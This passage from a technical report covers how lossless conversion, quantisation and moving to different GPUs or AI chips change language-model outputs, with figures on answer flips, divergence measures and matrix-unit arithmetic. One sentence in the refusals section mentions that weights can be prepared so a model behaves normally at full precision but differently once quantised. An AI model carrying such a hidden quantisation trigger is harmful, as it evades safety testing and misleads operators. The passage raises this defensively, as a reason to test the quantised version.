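Lossless conversion preserves every weight's value, but the inference engine may do different arithmetic with those weights. According to Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, serving software converts a model to the format it will run in, which can depend on a library's defaults or a configuration flag. An engineer who widens a BF16 file to FP32 might therefore unintentionally switch the whole computation to FP32.

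In a test by Du and colleagues, changing the arithmetic altered a model's output far more often than changing how its weights were rounded. They ran TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, on 100 maths problems with greedy decoding. With the weights kept in BF16, computing in BF16 and in FP32 gave identical texts only 42% of the time. They then stored the weights in BF16 and in FP16, which rounds them differently, and computed with both sets in FP32, and 88% of the texts were identical.

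Even if every weight in a BF16 model converts exactly to FP16, the arithmetic can fail. Jais 8B with exactly converted weights would still overflow, as in the earlier example, if the engine also computed in FP16.

A compression method can also use its own kernel. ZipServ's kernel decompresses weights and multiplies with them in a single operation, which made generation 1.22 times as fast on average as vLLM with uncompressed weights. The kernel restores the weights exactly, but it replaces the usual matrix multiplication and may add the products in a different order.

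Moving experts from the CPU to the GPU can change a model's outputs even when every weight keeps its value. Gu and colleagues tested this in IsoMoE's two modes: a fast mode, in which the GPU uses its own arithmetic, and an exact mode, in which it repeats the CPU's arithmetic step by step. When they moved some experts to the GPU, all 160 test outputs stayed the same in exact mode, but every output changed in fast mode, including the final answer for 10% of the problems.

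The safest way to compress a model is to do it only for storage and transfer. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) describes a method in which the CPU decompresses the whole model once, when it loads, and the usual kernels then run on ordinary BF16 weights. This saves no GPU memory, but it doesn't require any change to how the engine computes.

An engineer can check a storage change in three steps, starting with the cheapest:

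1. Compare the decoded weights. Load both versions, convert every tensor to FP32 with the same byte order, and compare hashes tensor by tensor. For a format that decompresses on the GPU, hash what the GPU kernel produces, since a separate decompression tool could be correct while the kernel has a bug. The tokeniser and prompt template often travel with the weights and need the same comparison.
2. Compare the computation formats. Check which format each engine uses for the weights in memory, for intermediate values and for the logits, and which kernels it selects. The number format named in the file doesn't settle this.
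3. Compare the logits. Run both versions on the same prompts, chip and batch, and compare every logit bit for bit.

If the weights don't match in the first step, the conversion changed them, and the engineer should assess it as quantisation. If the weights match but the logits don't, the file is fine and the difference comes from how the engine runs it.

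## Storing weights at lower precision

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, commonly 8 or 4 instead of 16. A 4-bit code can take only 16 values, so the conversion changes nearly every weight. The logits are then no longer bitwise identical (level 1), and greedy text rarely stays identical (level 2) beyond a short answer. Some 4-bit models are still very close to the original and others are far from it, so an engineer has to measure the difference.

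### Rounding a group of weights

One set of 16 values for a whole model would be far too coarse. Quantisation software therefore cuts each row of a weight matrix into groups, often of 128 weights, and gives each group its own set of values. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, use a simple version of the method. With *b*-bit codes it has five steps:

1. Find the smallest and largest weights in the group, min and max.
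2. Divide the range between them into 2ᵇ − 1 equal steps. The size of one step is the scale, s = (max − min) / (2ᵇ − 1).
3. Turn each weight w into a code, the nearest whole number of steps above min: q = round((w − min) / s).
4. Store the codes, plus one scale and one offset (min) for the group.
5. When the model runs, rebuild each weight as min + q × s.

For example, a group of four weights, −0.30, −0.07, 0.02 and 0.45, has a range of 0.75. The scale is therefore 0.75 / 15 = 0.05 with 4 bits and 0.75 / 255 ≈ 0.0029 with 8 bits.

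| Original weight | 4-bit code | Rebuilt | 8-bit code | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.3000 |
| −0.07 | 5 | −0.05 | 78 | −0.0706 |
| 0.02 | 6 | 0.00 | 109 | 0.0206 |
| 0.45 | 15 | 0.45 | 255 | 0.4500 |

A rebuilt weight is off by at most half a step, which is 0.025 with 4 bits and about 0.0015 with 8.

A single large weight can reduce the precision of its whole group. If the last weight were 4.5 instead of 0.45, the 4-bit scale would be 0.32, and −0.07 and 0.02 would both decode to 0.02. Smaller groups limit this effect but need more scales and offsets. If each scale and offset takes 16 bits, they add 32/g bits per weight for groups of g weights, so 4-bit storage takes 4.25 bits per weight in groups of 128 and 5 bits in groups of 32.

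Some formats avoid storing an offset by centring the steps on zero. For the group above, the steps would then have to cover −0.45 to 0.45, although no weight lies below −0.30. Each step would grow from 0.05 to 0.06, making the variance of the rounding error 44% larger, because it grows with the square of the step. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* reports that, on Llama-3.1-8B, centred steps needed 7.0 bits per weight to keep next-token predictions as close to the original model's as shifted steps did with 5.5 bits.

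More elaborate methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, run sample text through the model to decide how best to round the weights, so two 4-bit files of the same model can contain quite different values.

### Weights, activations and the attention cache

In weight-only quantisation, the kernel converts each stored weight back to 16 bits and multiplies it by 16-bit activations, the intermediate values of the forward pass. Engineers write this as W4A16 (4-bit weights, 16-bit activations) or W8A16. The conversion doesn't recover the original weights exactly, but the small errors are the same for every prompt.

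Other schemes round the activations too. With weights and activations both at 8 bits (W8A8), the chip can multiply them directly, which is faster. But the activations depend on the prompt, so their rounding errors do as well. A prompt that produces one unusually large activation can make the others less accurate.

A third target is the attention cache (or KV cache), where the engine stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them at every step. Rounding these results saves a lot of memory on long texts. It doesn't change the weights, so an engineer who compared only the weights of the two deployments would miss the change.

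### What equal accuracy hides

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. After quantisation, 40 of its right answers become wrong and 38 of its wrong answers become right. Accuracy falls only from 70% to 69.8%, even though 7.8% of the answers have switched between right and wrong.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, called these switches flips and proposed reporting them alongside accuracy. They took five Llama 2 and Yi chat models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, applied up to six quantisation schemes to each, and compared the results with the 16-bit originals on seven benchmarks with short answers. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question:

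| Scheme | What it rounds | Change in accuracy (points) | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8-bit | weights | −0.01 | 0.26% |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | weights and activations | −0.55 | 3.32% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | weights and activations | −0.24 | 3.73% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | weights | −0.76 | 4.05% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | weights | −0.45 | 4.26% |

Accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model's answers changed. SmoothQuant lost less than half as much accuracy as 8-bit bitsandbytes but flipped more answers. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, a 4-bit version of the smallest Llama 2 had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but 6.09% of its answers had flipped. The number of flipped answers also varied more than tenfold among the three 8-bit schemes. Rounding the activations is the most likely cause, although the schemes differ in other ways too.

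These counts leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them raises the figure for 8-bit bitsandbytes from 3.32% to 4.61%. One passage in the paper also calls the larger number "flips", so a figure quoted under that name could be either count.

Gains and losses nearly cancel because wrong answers change more easily than right ones. Any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a random change to a wrong answer on a four-option question corrects it only one time in three. But a small disturbance can swap the model's first and second choices only when the margin, the gap in probability between them, is small, and models tend to have smaller margins when they are wrong. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MMLU, the average margin was 0.758 on right answers and 0.434 on wrong ones.

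Out of every 1,000 MMLU questions, this model gets about 632 right and 368 wrong. A 4-bit bitsandbytes version changed 5.0% of the right answers (32) and 13.2% of the wrong ones (49). About 24 of those 49 became correct, so the model lost 32 right answers and gained 24, and its accuracy fell by only 0.8 points.

Longer answers flip more often. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems that the model solves in several written steps, an 8-bit version of a Cohere model scored 69.5%, the same as the original, but 12.4% of the answers flipped, 82 from right to wrong and 82 from wrong to right. Quantisation may not have caused all of these flips, since even an unmodified deployment can produce different solutions when its batches change.

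Perplexity, another popular measure, has the same weakness. It is *e* raised to the average negative log probability a model gives the tokens of a reference text, so gains on some tokens can cancel losses on others. Dutta and colleagues showed this by adding random noise to a model's log probabilities. Perplexity stayed at 5.70, but the share of tokens the model would have picked correctly fell from 61.3% to 42.5%.

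Flips alone don't show that a model has become worse. When GPT-4 graded conversations on a ten-point scale, the largest Llama 2 scored 7.43 at 16 bits and between 6.80 and 7.23 after quantisation, but some smaller models scored higher than their originals, which Dutta and colleagues attributed to noise in the grading. They also read the answers themselves and judged the 8-bit and 4-bit versions significantly worse. I find that judgement less convincing, because one of their examples is ambiguous. It asks what happens to the orbit of a satellite that slows down, and they mark the quantised models wrong for saying that the orbit shrinks. A slower circular orbit is a larger one, but a satellite that brakes does drop to a lower orbit.

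### Counting changed tokens

The number of benchmark answers that flip depends on the benchmark. A more general approach is to count next-token flips, which are positions where the original and altered models have different top choices for the next token. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, counted these flips for 802 altered copies of 19 models. The nine kinds of alteration included plain rounding, GPTQ, AWQ, quantising the attention cache, removing weights or whole layers, and adding random noise.

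The comparison used teacher forcing, which means feeding both models the same fixed text, so that one different token doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. Let T be the number of positions in the text, and let pₜ(v) and qₜ(v) be the probabilities that the original and the altered model give to token v at position t. Felicio computed three averages:

- Token flip rate = (number of positions where pₜ and qₜ have different top tokens) / T
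- Total variation: TV = (1/T) Σₜ ½ Σᵥ |pₜ(v) − qₜ(v)|
- KL divergence: KL = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) ln[pₜ(v) / qₜ(v)]

The four-word example from earlier shows how these measures differ. The original model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. If quantisation moves 0.04 from "all" to "the", the total variation is 0.04, the KL divergence is about 0.0042, and "all" is still the most likely word. If it moves 0.08, "the" becomes the most likely word, with 0.41 to 0.36 for "all". Total variation doubles to 0.08, but KL divergence roughly quadruples, to 0.0167.

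Total variation predicted the token flip rate well. The flip rate divided by total variation had a median of 1.05, and for 95% of the copies this ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29. A reported total variation of 0.02 therefore suggests that about 2.1% of the model's top choices changed, and probably between 1.8% and 2.6%.

This is an empirical regularity, not a theorem. In the earlier example, making every logit ten times as large gave a total variation of about 0.51 and no flips. What Felicio does prove is that a token can only flip if the total variation at its position is at least half the leader's margin. In the example, the margin is 0.11, so a flip requires a total variation of at least 0.055. It follows that for any margin h,

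token flip rate ≤ F(h) + 2 × TV / h,

where F(h) is the share of positions with a margin below h. This guarantee is loose. If a tenth of positions have margins below 0.2 and total variation is 0.01, the bound allows 20% of tokens to flip, while the usual ratio predicts about 1%.

The reason for a ratio near one is clearest when only two tokens compete. Suppose quantisation shifts the first token's logit lead over the second by a small random amount Δ, up or down equally often. If small leads of every size are equally common, with a share ρ of all positions per unit of lead, then the flip rate is ρ × (average |Δ|) / 2. The formula divides by 2 because only downward shifts can cause a flip.

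The first token's probability is σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ), so a small shift changes it by σ(g) × (1 − σ(g)) × |Δ|. The sum of these changes over all leads from zero upwards is also ρ × (average |Δ|) / 2, because σ(g) rises by one half, from ½ to 1. The flip rate and total variation are therefore equal.

Real models differ from this in two ways. Large leads are rarer than small ones, which raises the ratio, and tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers it. The two effects largely cancelled in the models Felicio measured.

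### Why KL divergence is harder to read

Reports on quantised models usually give KL divergence. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the shift in the logits, while token flips grow in proportion to the shift, so the flip rate is proportional to the square root of KL. With plain rounding, Felicio's 8-bit copies had a median KL of 0.0009 and the 4-bit copies had 0.108, which is 120 times as much. By the square-root rule, the 4-bit copies would have only about 11 times as many token flips.

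The same effect can exaggerate improvements. Some developers train a model further with the rounding in place, so that it learns to compensate. In the Gemma 3 models that Felicio checked, this reduced KL to 29–57% of its level under ordinary quantisation, but reduced token flips only to 55–77% of theirs.

A bigger problem is that the conversion from KL to flips depends on the text, because it takes the square root of a KL already averaged over all positions. Two texts can have the same average KL of 0.01 but different numbers of flips. In the first, every position has a KL of 0.01, so the square root is 0.1 everywhere. In the second, a quarter of the positions have a KL of 0.04 and the rest have none, so the square roots average 0.05 and there would be about half as many flips. Maths solutions resemble the second text, since most of their tokens are nearly certain and most of the change occurs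 in a few.

Across 54 combinations of model and text, the ratio of the token flip rate to √KL ranged from 0.130 to 0.565, so a KL of 0.01 could correspond to flips in 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens. Felicio also checked how often ranking two copies by each measure contradicted their flip rates, considering only pairs whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. For one model on one text, KL gave the wrong order in 0.2% of pairs. Across different models and texts, KL gave the wrong order in 10.8% of pairs and total variation in 1.3%. KL is adequate for choosing between two quantised versions of a model tested on the same text, but not for comparing numbers from separate reports.

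Felicio then ran two tests with predictions registered in advance. The first used Python code, a kind of text not used earlier in the study. The ratio of token flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models. One of the predictions about KL, that different kinds of alteration would share a single conversion curve, failed for all eight.

The second test used three new models and included quantised copies of one of them released by its own developer. The ratio stayed within its earlier range for 37 of 38 quantised copies, but on code it fell to a median of 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, both below the registered floor of 0.99. Anyone using total variation to estimate token flips in a new model should allow for an error of at least 10%.

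The relation also remains untested for FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that many services use. Felicio tried FP8, but 10 of the 12 runs produced infinite or undefined logits.

None of these measures shows whether the changed tokens matter. Felicio compared two methods of removing weights from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, at the same KL and nearly the same token flip rate on GSM8K. One method lowered the model's accuracy by 33.3 points, and the other raised it by 4.8.

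### "Statistically lossless" quantisation

Since most services sample at random, their answers vary from run to run anyway. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* builds on this observation and calls a quantised model lossless if its differences from the original are small enough. The paper has two definitions:

- A model is task-lossless if its benchmark scores stay within the variation that sampling already causes. In practice, the researchers required the average score to be at least 99% of the original's.
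- A model is distribution-lossless if its next-token probabilities are practically indistinguishable from the original's. The target here was an "expected acceptance rate" of 0.99, or 0.985 for some models.

The expected acceptance rate is the overlap between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over N positions:

EAR = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ min(pᵢ(k), qᵢ(k)).

The inner sum covers the original model's ten most likely tokens. If it covered the full vocabulary, it would equal one minus the total variation distance, so an EAR of 0.99 corresponds to a total variation distance of roughly 0.01.

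To hit these targets with as few bits as possible, the researchers measured how sensitive each layer was and gave the sensitive ones more bits. They also tested ordinary 4-bit versions with the same number of bits throughout:

| Model | Average score kept by an ordinary 4-bit version | Bits per weight, task-lossless | Bits per weight, distribution-lossless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.6% | 4.72 | 5.70 |
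| Qwen3-32B | 99.1% | 3.59 | 4.98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.9% | 3.30 | 5.19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.8% | 3.59 | 6.55 |

(The figures for Qwen3.5-27B count only the layers that the method quantises, and its 4-bit version is the developer's own release.)

Ordinary 4-bit quantisation therefore did not measurably lower the average score in the two best cases, and lowered Qwen3-32B's only slightly. But an average can hide a large loss on one benchmark. Most of Qwen3-8B's loss came from a version of MMLU in which the model reasons before answering, where its score fell from 71.2% to 60.0%. Its other scores changed by less than two points.

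A model can meet the task-lossless definition and still be far from meeting the distribution-lossless one. A 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B made with another method, QTIP, kept 99.9% of the average score, which easily qualified it as task-lossless. But its EAR was only 0.954, so its total variation was more than four times the limit for distribution-lossless.

Even distribution-lossless models do not give identical outputs. The researchers had Qwen3-8B write greedy answers to 15 prompts, up to 512 tokens each, and fed the answers to the 5.70-bit version by teacher forcing. That version's top choice differed from the original's at 124 of 6,531 positions (1.9%). Each answer contained at least one such position, so under greedy decoding the quantised model would have departed from the original text and failed level 2 on all 15 prompts.

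The paper describes these differences as minor matters of style, such as synonyms and punctuation. But teacher forcing returns the model to the original text after every difference, so it can't show how the answer would have continued. The 1.9% is also nearly twice what Felicio's ratio would predict from a total variation of 0.01. The researchers measured the EAR on different text from the 15 prompts, which may explain the gap. That possibility is a good reason to measure a quantised model on the kind of text it will handle.

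### Small models lose more

The large models in these studies mostly tolerated 4 bits. Small ones can do much worse. Khan and T applied plain rounding, in groups of 128 and without any sample text, to a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. They then asked it 8,398 multiple-choice questions:

| Version | Accuracy | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 49.6% | |
| 8-bit | 49.5% | 5.0% (from the original) |
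| 6-bit | 49.8% | 15.8% (from the 8-bit version) |
| 4-bit | 36.8% | 50.6% (from the 8-bit version) |
| 3-bit | 24.6% | 74.3% (from the 8-bit version) |

Changed answers include those that went from one wrong answer to another. The 6-bit version's score is the most misleading, because it was slightly higher than the original's even though nearly one answer in six had changed. The 3-bit version scored no better than guessing.

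Larger models tolerate 4-bit storage better, but it still changed the behaviour of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. Even with smaller groups of 32, the model scored 60.8% at 4 bits, compared with 67.5% at 8 bits, and 27.8% of its answers differed. A method such as GPTQ or AWQ might have done better than plain rounding in both cases.

### Reasoning, long inputs and refusals

Quantisation can also change how long a model takes to reach the same answer. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they reply, and users or operators pay for those tokens. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* reports a test of Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K problems, with three runs of each:

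| Version | Correct answers | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 94.1% | 2,051 |
| 5.70-bit, distribution-lossless | 93.8% | 2,051 |
| 4.72-bit, task-lossless | 94.7% | 2,097 |
| Ordinary 4-bit | 94.6% | 2,111 |

The last two versions were at least as accurate as the original, but their reasoning was 2% to 3% longer. Runs of the same problem varied by about 19%, so the researchers could detect this increase only by comparing the versions problem by problem. It would still raise costs for an operator who serves millions of such answers. GSM8K is also easy for current models, so the result is weak evidence about harder problems that take far longer chains of thought.

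The paper provides only indirect evidence about long inputs, because it tested noise in the weights rather than a quantised attention cache, which grows with the length of the input. The researchers added random noise to the weights of six models, scaled to resemble quantisation error, and tested them on several kinds of task. Accuracy was most stable on finding facts in long documents and fell first on maths and code. All the models kept their original accuracy as long as KL divergence stayed below 0.01.

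None of the four studies measured whether quantised models still refuse harmful requests. Scores on maths and general knowledge don't show this, because a model could keep all of its knowledge and still answer a request it used to refuse. Safety tests of the original model aren't enough either, because someone can prepare a model's weights so that it behaves normally at full precision and differently once quantised. An operator who needs the refusals to stay the same has to test them on the quantised version.

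## Running the model on a different chip

Moving a model to a different chip doesn't change the weights, but it can change the arithmetic done with them. The JRC study treats such a move as harmless as long as it doesn't affect the output. Two cards of the same product usually give exactly the same output, but different products usually don't, because they differ in how they add numbers, how they approximate some functions and which kernels they run.

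### How a matrix unit adds numbers

GPUs multiply matrices with special circuits, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores and AMD calls matrix cores. Each circuit multiplies several pairs of numbers and adds the products to a running total, called the accumulator. Most of these circuits don't follow the IEEE 754 floating-point standard, and their makers don't document how they round, so researchers infer the rules by feeding in carefully chosen numbers. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, did this for eleven NVIDIA GPUs, then refined their software models of the tensor cores until the models matched the hardware bit for bit on large sets of random inputs.

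With BF16 or FP16 inputs, NVIDIA's A100 handles eight products at a time:

1. It multiplies the eight pairs without rounding the products.
2. It finds the largest exponent among the eight products and the accumulator, and lines up all nine numbers to match, much as people line up decimal points before adding by hand.
3. It keeps 24 binary digits after the point and drops the rest without rounding.
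4. It adds the nine numbers exactly.
5. It shortens the total to FP32, again by dropping digits.

Suppose the accumulator holds 1 and the unit adds four products, each equal to 2⁻²⁵. The exact total is 1 + 2⁻²³, the next FP32 number after 1. On the A100, each product lies one place beyond the last binary digit the unit keeps, so the unit drops all four and the total stays at 1. The newer H100 keeps one more digit and gets the exact total.

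Within one such step, the order of the numbers doesn't affect the result, as *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) confirmed for an older NVIDIA generation. But the result does depend on how the numbers are grouped into steps. The A100 adds sixteen products in two steps and shortens the total twice, while the H100 adds them in one step.

AMD's units follow other rules. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, found that the MI210 adds products in pairs and rounds after every addition, while the MI300X adds eight products first and the accumulator afterwards. The last two columns below apply the rules for each chip to an accumulator of 1 and a few tiny products:

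| Chip | Products per step | Binary digits kept | Final step | 1 + four products of 2⁻²⁵ | 1 + three products of 2⁻²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, L40S | 8 | 24 | drops digits | 1 | 1 |
| H100, B200 | 16 | 25 | drops digits | 1 + 2⁻²³ | 1 |
| MI210 | 4 | FP32 after each addition | rounds to nearest | 1 + 2⁻²³ | 1 + 2⁻²³ |
| MI300X | 8 | 24 for the products | rounds to nearest | 1 + 2⁻²³ | 1 + 2⁻²³ |

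(Some of the MI210's BF16 instructions take two products per step instead of four.)

The two AMD chips agree on both of these sums but can differ on others. With an empty accumulator and the products 1 and 1.5 × 2⁻²⁴, the MI210 gives 1 + 2⁻²³ and the MI300X gives 1. Khattak and colleagues conclude that no software setting can make the units of different chips agree.

A model moved from an NVIDIA chip to an AMD one could fail a test of identical outputs even though its arithmetic had become more accurate. Dropping digits always pulls a total towards zero, whereas rounding to the nearest number causes errors in both directions. When Khattak and colleagues simulated high-precision matrix multiplication built from 16-bit pieces, NVIDIA's B200 had consistently larger errors than the AMD chips, and its errors grew with the length of the sums.

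The table covers only 16-bit inputs. For FP8, the L40S and the H100's native FP8 unit keep 13 binary digits, while the B200 keeps 25. The H100 has a second FP8 instruction, which converts the numbers to FP16 and uses the FP16 unit. So two kernels can use different arithmetic for the same FP8 numbers on the same chip.

### Exponentials, square roots and the choice of kernel

A model also computes exponentials for the softmax, and reciprocal square roots to rescale the activations in each layer. IEEE 754 doesn't require exact rounding for functions such as the exponential, and NVIDIA GPUs approximate them with lookup tables that differ between chip designs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that these approximations always return the same result for the same input, but the result can be off by up to two units in the last binary place.

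Software is another source of differences between chips. NVIDIA's cuBLAS library contains many kernels for multiplying matrices and selects one according to the chip and the shape of the matrices. Cooper and colleagues ran seven FP32 matrix multiplications on an A100, an L40S and an H100. The A100 and L40S gave different bits on all seven, although their matrix units treat 16-bit numbers identically. In each mismatch, 88–99% of the output values differed, but by at most five millionths of the output's scale. When two chips gave the same bits, the library had selected the same kernel for both.

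Some software instead times several candidate kernels on the chip and keeps the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran one such search on three chips for nine matrix shapes, and it selected the same settings on all three chips for only three shapes. Repeating the search on a single chip changed the choice for one shape, because the ranking of candidates with nearly equal speeds varied by chance.

### Comparing real cards

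Cankaya tested how these differences affect whole models. He rented NVIDIA GPUs from two cloud companies and ran two unmodified inference engines, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, without special settings for determinism. He compared log probabilities and, in Transformers, the hidden states (the activations passed between layers). Most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long, and he used teacher forcing to keep the text the same.

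The results were bitwise identical whenever the GPU product, software versions, number format, kernels, parallelism and batch size stayed the same, except in some integer-quantised models whose kernels add numbers in a random order. A100s from the two companies matched, even though one was a plug-in card and the other a server module.

Two A100 cards still match when their chips have different manufacturing defects. The chip has 128 processor blocks, but NVIDIA sells the server version with 108 of them switched on. The two cards may use different blocks, but each uses 108, and all the blocks do the same arithmetic.

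To compare GPU products, Cankaya ran Qwen2.5-7B in FP16 ten times on each, using a 1,134-token prompt. The figures below are L2 distances between hidden states (the square root of the summed squared differences), so zero means the hidden states were equal.

| | A100 | A40 | H100 and H200 | L40S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0 | 0.496 | 0.526 | 0.450 |
| A40 | 0.496 | 0 | 0.549 | 0.576 |
| H100 and H200 | 0.526 | 0.549 | 0 | 0.456 |
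| L40S | 0.450 | 0.576 | 0.456 | 0 |

The H100 and H200 share a column because the H200 and two versions of the H100 gave identical results. The pattern was the same in batches of two and four requests.

Chips from the same generation don't always produce identical outputs. The A100 and the A40 both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation, but the distance between them is not zero. This doesn't fit Cankaya's explanation that every non-zero distance marks a boundary between chip designs. The chips' matrix units probably don't explain the difference either, since Khattak and Mikaitis found identical arithmetic in the A100 and the A2, a close relative of the A40. A more likely cause is that cuBLAS selects different kernels for the A100 and the A40.

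### Reproducing a GPU's results on a CPU

Cankaya also wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary CPU and predicts a GPU's results bit for bit. It follows the matrix unit's rules for lining up and dropping digits. It looks up exponentials in a table that Cankaya made by recording the GPU's output for every possible 32-bit input. It also copies the order in which each kernel adds numbers and rounds to BF16 wherever the GPU does.

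He used Qwen3-4B, a model with 36 layers, to check it against real GPUs. Each layer has an attention block, which draws on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately.

| Part of the model | GPUs | Text length (tokens) | Values that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feed-forward block | A100, L40, L40S, H100 | up to 8,000 | none, with one exception |
| One attention block | A100 | 4,000 | none of about 71 million |
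| Whole model | A100 | 32 and 250 | none |

The exception was the H100 with 100 tokens, where 37.9% of the values in one multiplication differed. cuBLAS had selected a proprietary kernel, and Cankaya had not worked out the order in which it adds numbers. With the open-source library CUTLASS, the emulator matched the H100 at that length too.

These matches are strong evidence that the differences between NVIDIA chips come from fixed rules rather than noise, but they cover only one fairly small model. Cankaya did not emulate mixture-of-experts models or AMD chips, and he validated the complete model only on the A100. An operator could in principle use such an emulator to find out what a retired GPU would have returned, but would first have to extend it to the model they run.

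### Which changes matter most

Cankaya roughly ranks the causes by how much difference they made in his experiments. Number format and quantisation made the most, followed by the routine used to compute attention, then the GPU product. Batch size, splitting layers across chips, and whether the engine is reading the prompt or generating new tokens made the least.

Part of the evidence is a set of tests in which he changed the GPU and one other thing at once. He then divided the total difference in log probabilities by the difference that changing the GPU alone would cause:

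| Change made along with the GPU | Ratio when reading a prompt | Ratio when generating |
|---|---|---|
| One 4-bit format (AWQ) to another (GPTQ) | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Attention implementation | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Number of GPUs sharing each layer | 0.90 | not tested |

A ratio near 1 means that the extra change added little detectable difference beyond that between GPUs. It doesn't mean that changing the batch size alone has as large an effect as changing the GPU. The first row is unsurprising because AWQ and GPTQ produce different weights.

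The second row is the most useful for planning a move, because a new chip may need a different attention implementation, which could alter the outputs much more than the chip's own arithmetic does. An engineer can isolate the chip's effect by first switching the attention implementation on the old chip and measuring that change separately. The ranking is based on only a few models, though, all run on NVIDIA GPUs.

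### AMD, Google and Amazon chips

The best evidence about moving language models to another vendor's chip is Fuadi and colleagues' comparison of an NVIDIA A100 with an AMD MI210. Few of the logits matched. To find out why, they ran one matrix multiplication from a model in three ways on both chips. With each vendor's own library, 14,738 of the 15,552 results differed between the chips. With a kernel that added blocks of products in the same order on both chips, 15,211 differed. When they avoided the matrix units and added the products one at a time, all the results were identical.

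In the second test, choosing the same kernel wasn't enough to make the results match. Even in the first block, where there was no order left for the kernel to fix, 1,022 of 1,728 results differed. This is expected from the rules above, because the A100 drops digits while the MI210 rounds after each addition.

The effect on predictions varied widely between models. The KL divergence between predictions on the two chips was 0.0071 for Jais 8B, about 30 times as high as for Llama-3.1-8B, although the test questions were not all the same. In the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, 99.5% of expert choices in the first layer were the same on both chips. In the other 0.5%, a small numerical difference sent a token through different weights, which could make the difference much larger.

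The matrix units in Google's TPU chips take BF16 inputs and accumulate in FP32, according to *TorchTPU* (2026). NVIDIA's units can do this too, but the results can still differ. *Formally Verified Synthesizable Floating-Point Data Types in ARCH HDL* (2026) points out that the vendors share only the accumulator's format and, for example, treat extremely small numbers differently.

The most detailed measurements on TPUs come from AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them, rather than text. For each random seed, it generates five candidate structures and ranks them. In *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, Pazienza (2026) ran the model with the same weights, inputs and seeds on two generations of TPU, three NVIDIA GPUs and a CPU. Switching from TPU v5e to v6e changed the top-ranked candidate in 18.0% of 300 predictions, even with the same compiler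 version and precision settings. Recompiling the program on either TPU never changed the top-ranked candidate.

Most of these changes made little practical difference, because the top two candidates often had almost equal scores and similar structures. Changing the hardware switched a prediction between correct and incorrect in 3.3% to 3.7% of cases, compared with about 10% for a new seed. These percentages don't apply to language models, which make a long series of choices, each depending on the previous ones.

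Pazienza also warns that the default settings in Google's JAX library can make the same code run at different precisions on different chips. If a program requests an FP32 matrix multiplication without specifying the precision, a TPU rounds the inputs to BF16. An NVIDIA GPU rounds them to TF32, which has three more mantissa bits, and a CPU keeps full FP32.

There seems to be no public bit-level comparison of Amazon's Trainium chips with a GPU. *DIFFLET* (2026) describes Trainium2 as having one engine for matrix multiplication and others for normalisation and activations, with a compiler that builds programs for fixed input sizes. These features don't determine how closely its outputs match another chip's. Bit-level evidence also appears to be missing for Intel's Gaudi3. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) ran the same prompts on Gaudi3, NVIDIA and AMD chips, but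 compared scores, which is a level 4 test.

### What to assume before a move

An engineer who moves a model to another card of the same product can expect bitwise-identical logits if the software, number format, parallelism and batch stay the same. Software is the most likely cause of a difference, since a new machine often comes with newer libraries. On the A100, Cankaya found that updating CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, from version 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing, but the hidden states under versions 11.8 and 12.1 differed by 1–5%. Kernels chosen by timing are another risk. In Pazienza's tests, recompiling AlphaFold 3 on the same type of GPU, an L4, changed the top candidate in 7.3% of predictions. Comparing hashes of the logits from both machines for a few prompts of different lengths should reveal most problems of either kind.

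It is safer to assume that a newer generation of chip from the same vendor will produce different logits. The H200 matched the H100 in Cankaya's test, but the test covered only one model and one prompt length. The B200 has the same 16-bit matrix arithmetic as the H100, but its logits will match only if the library also selects kernels that add in the same order. In FP8, the arithmetic itself differs, because the B200's and H100's native FP8 units keep different numbers of digits.

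With another vendor's chip, most logits will probably differ, and no choice of kernel will prevent this while the matrix units do the arithmetic. The realistic aim is level 3, the same output distribution within a stated tolerance, measured on the model and text that the service actually uses. The engineer should also set the precision of every operation explicitly. The MI300X encodes FP8 differently from NVIDIA's chips, and in the more precise of the two FP8 variants its largest number is 240 instead of 448. FP8 weights therefore need converting before the first forward pass, and that conversion needs the same check as any other change of storage format.

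## Changing batch size, computation routines and the number of chips

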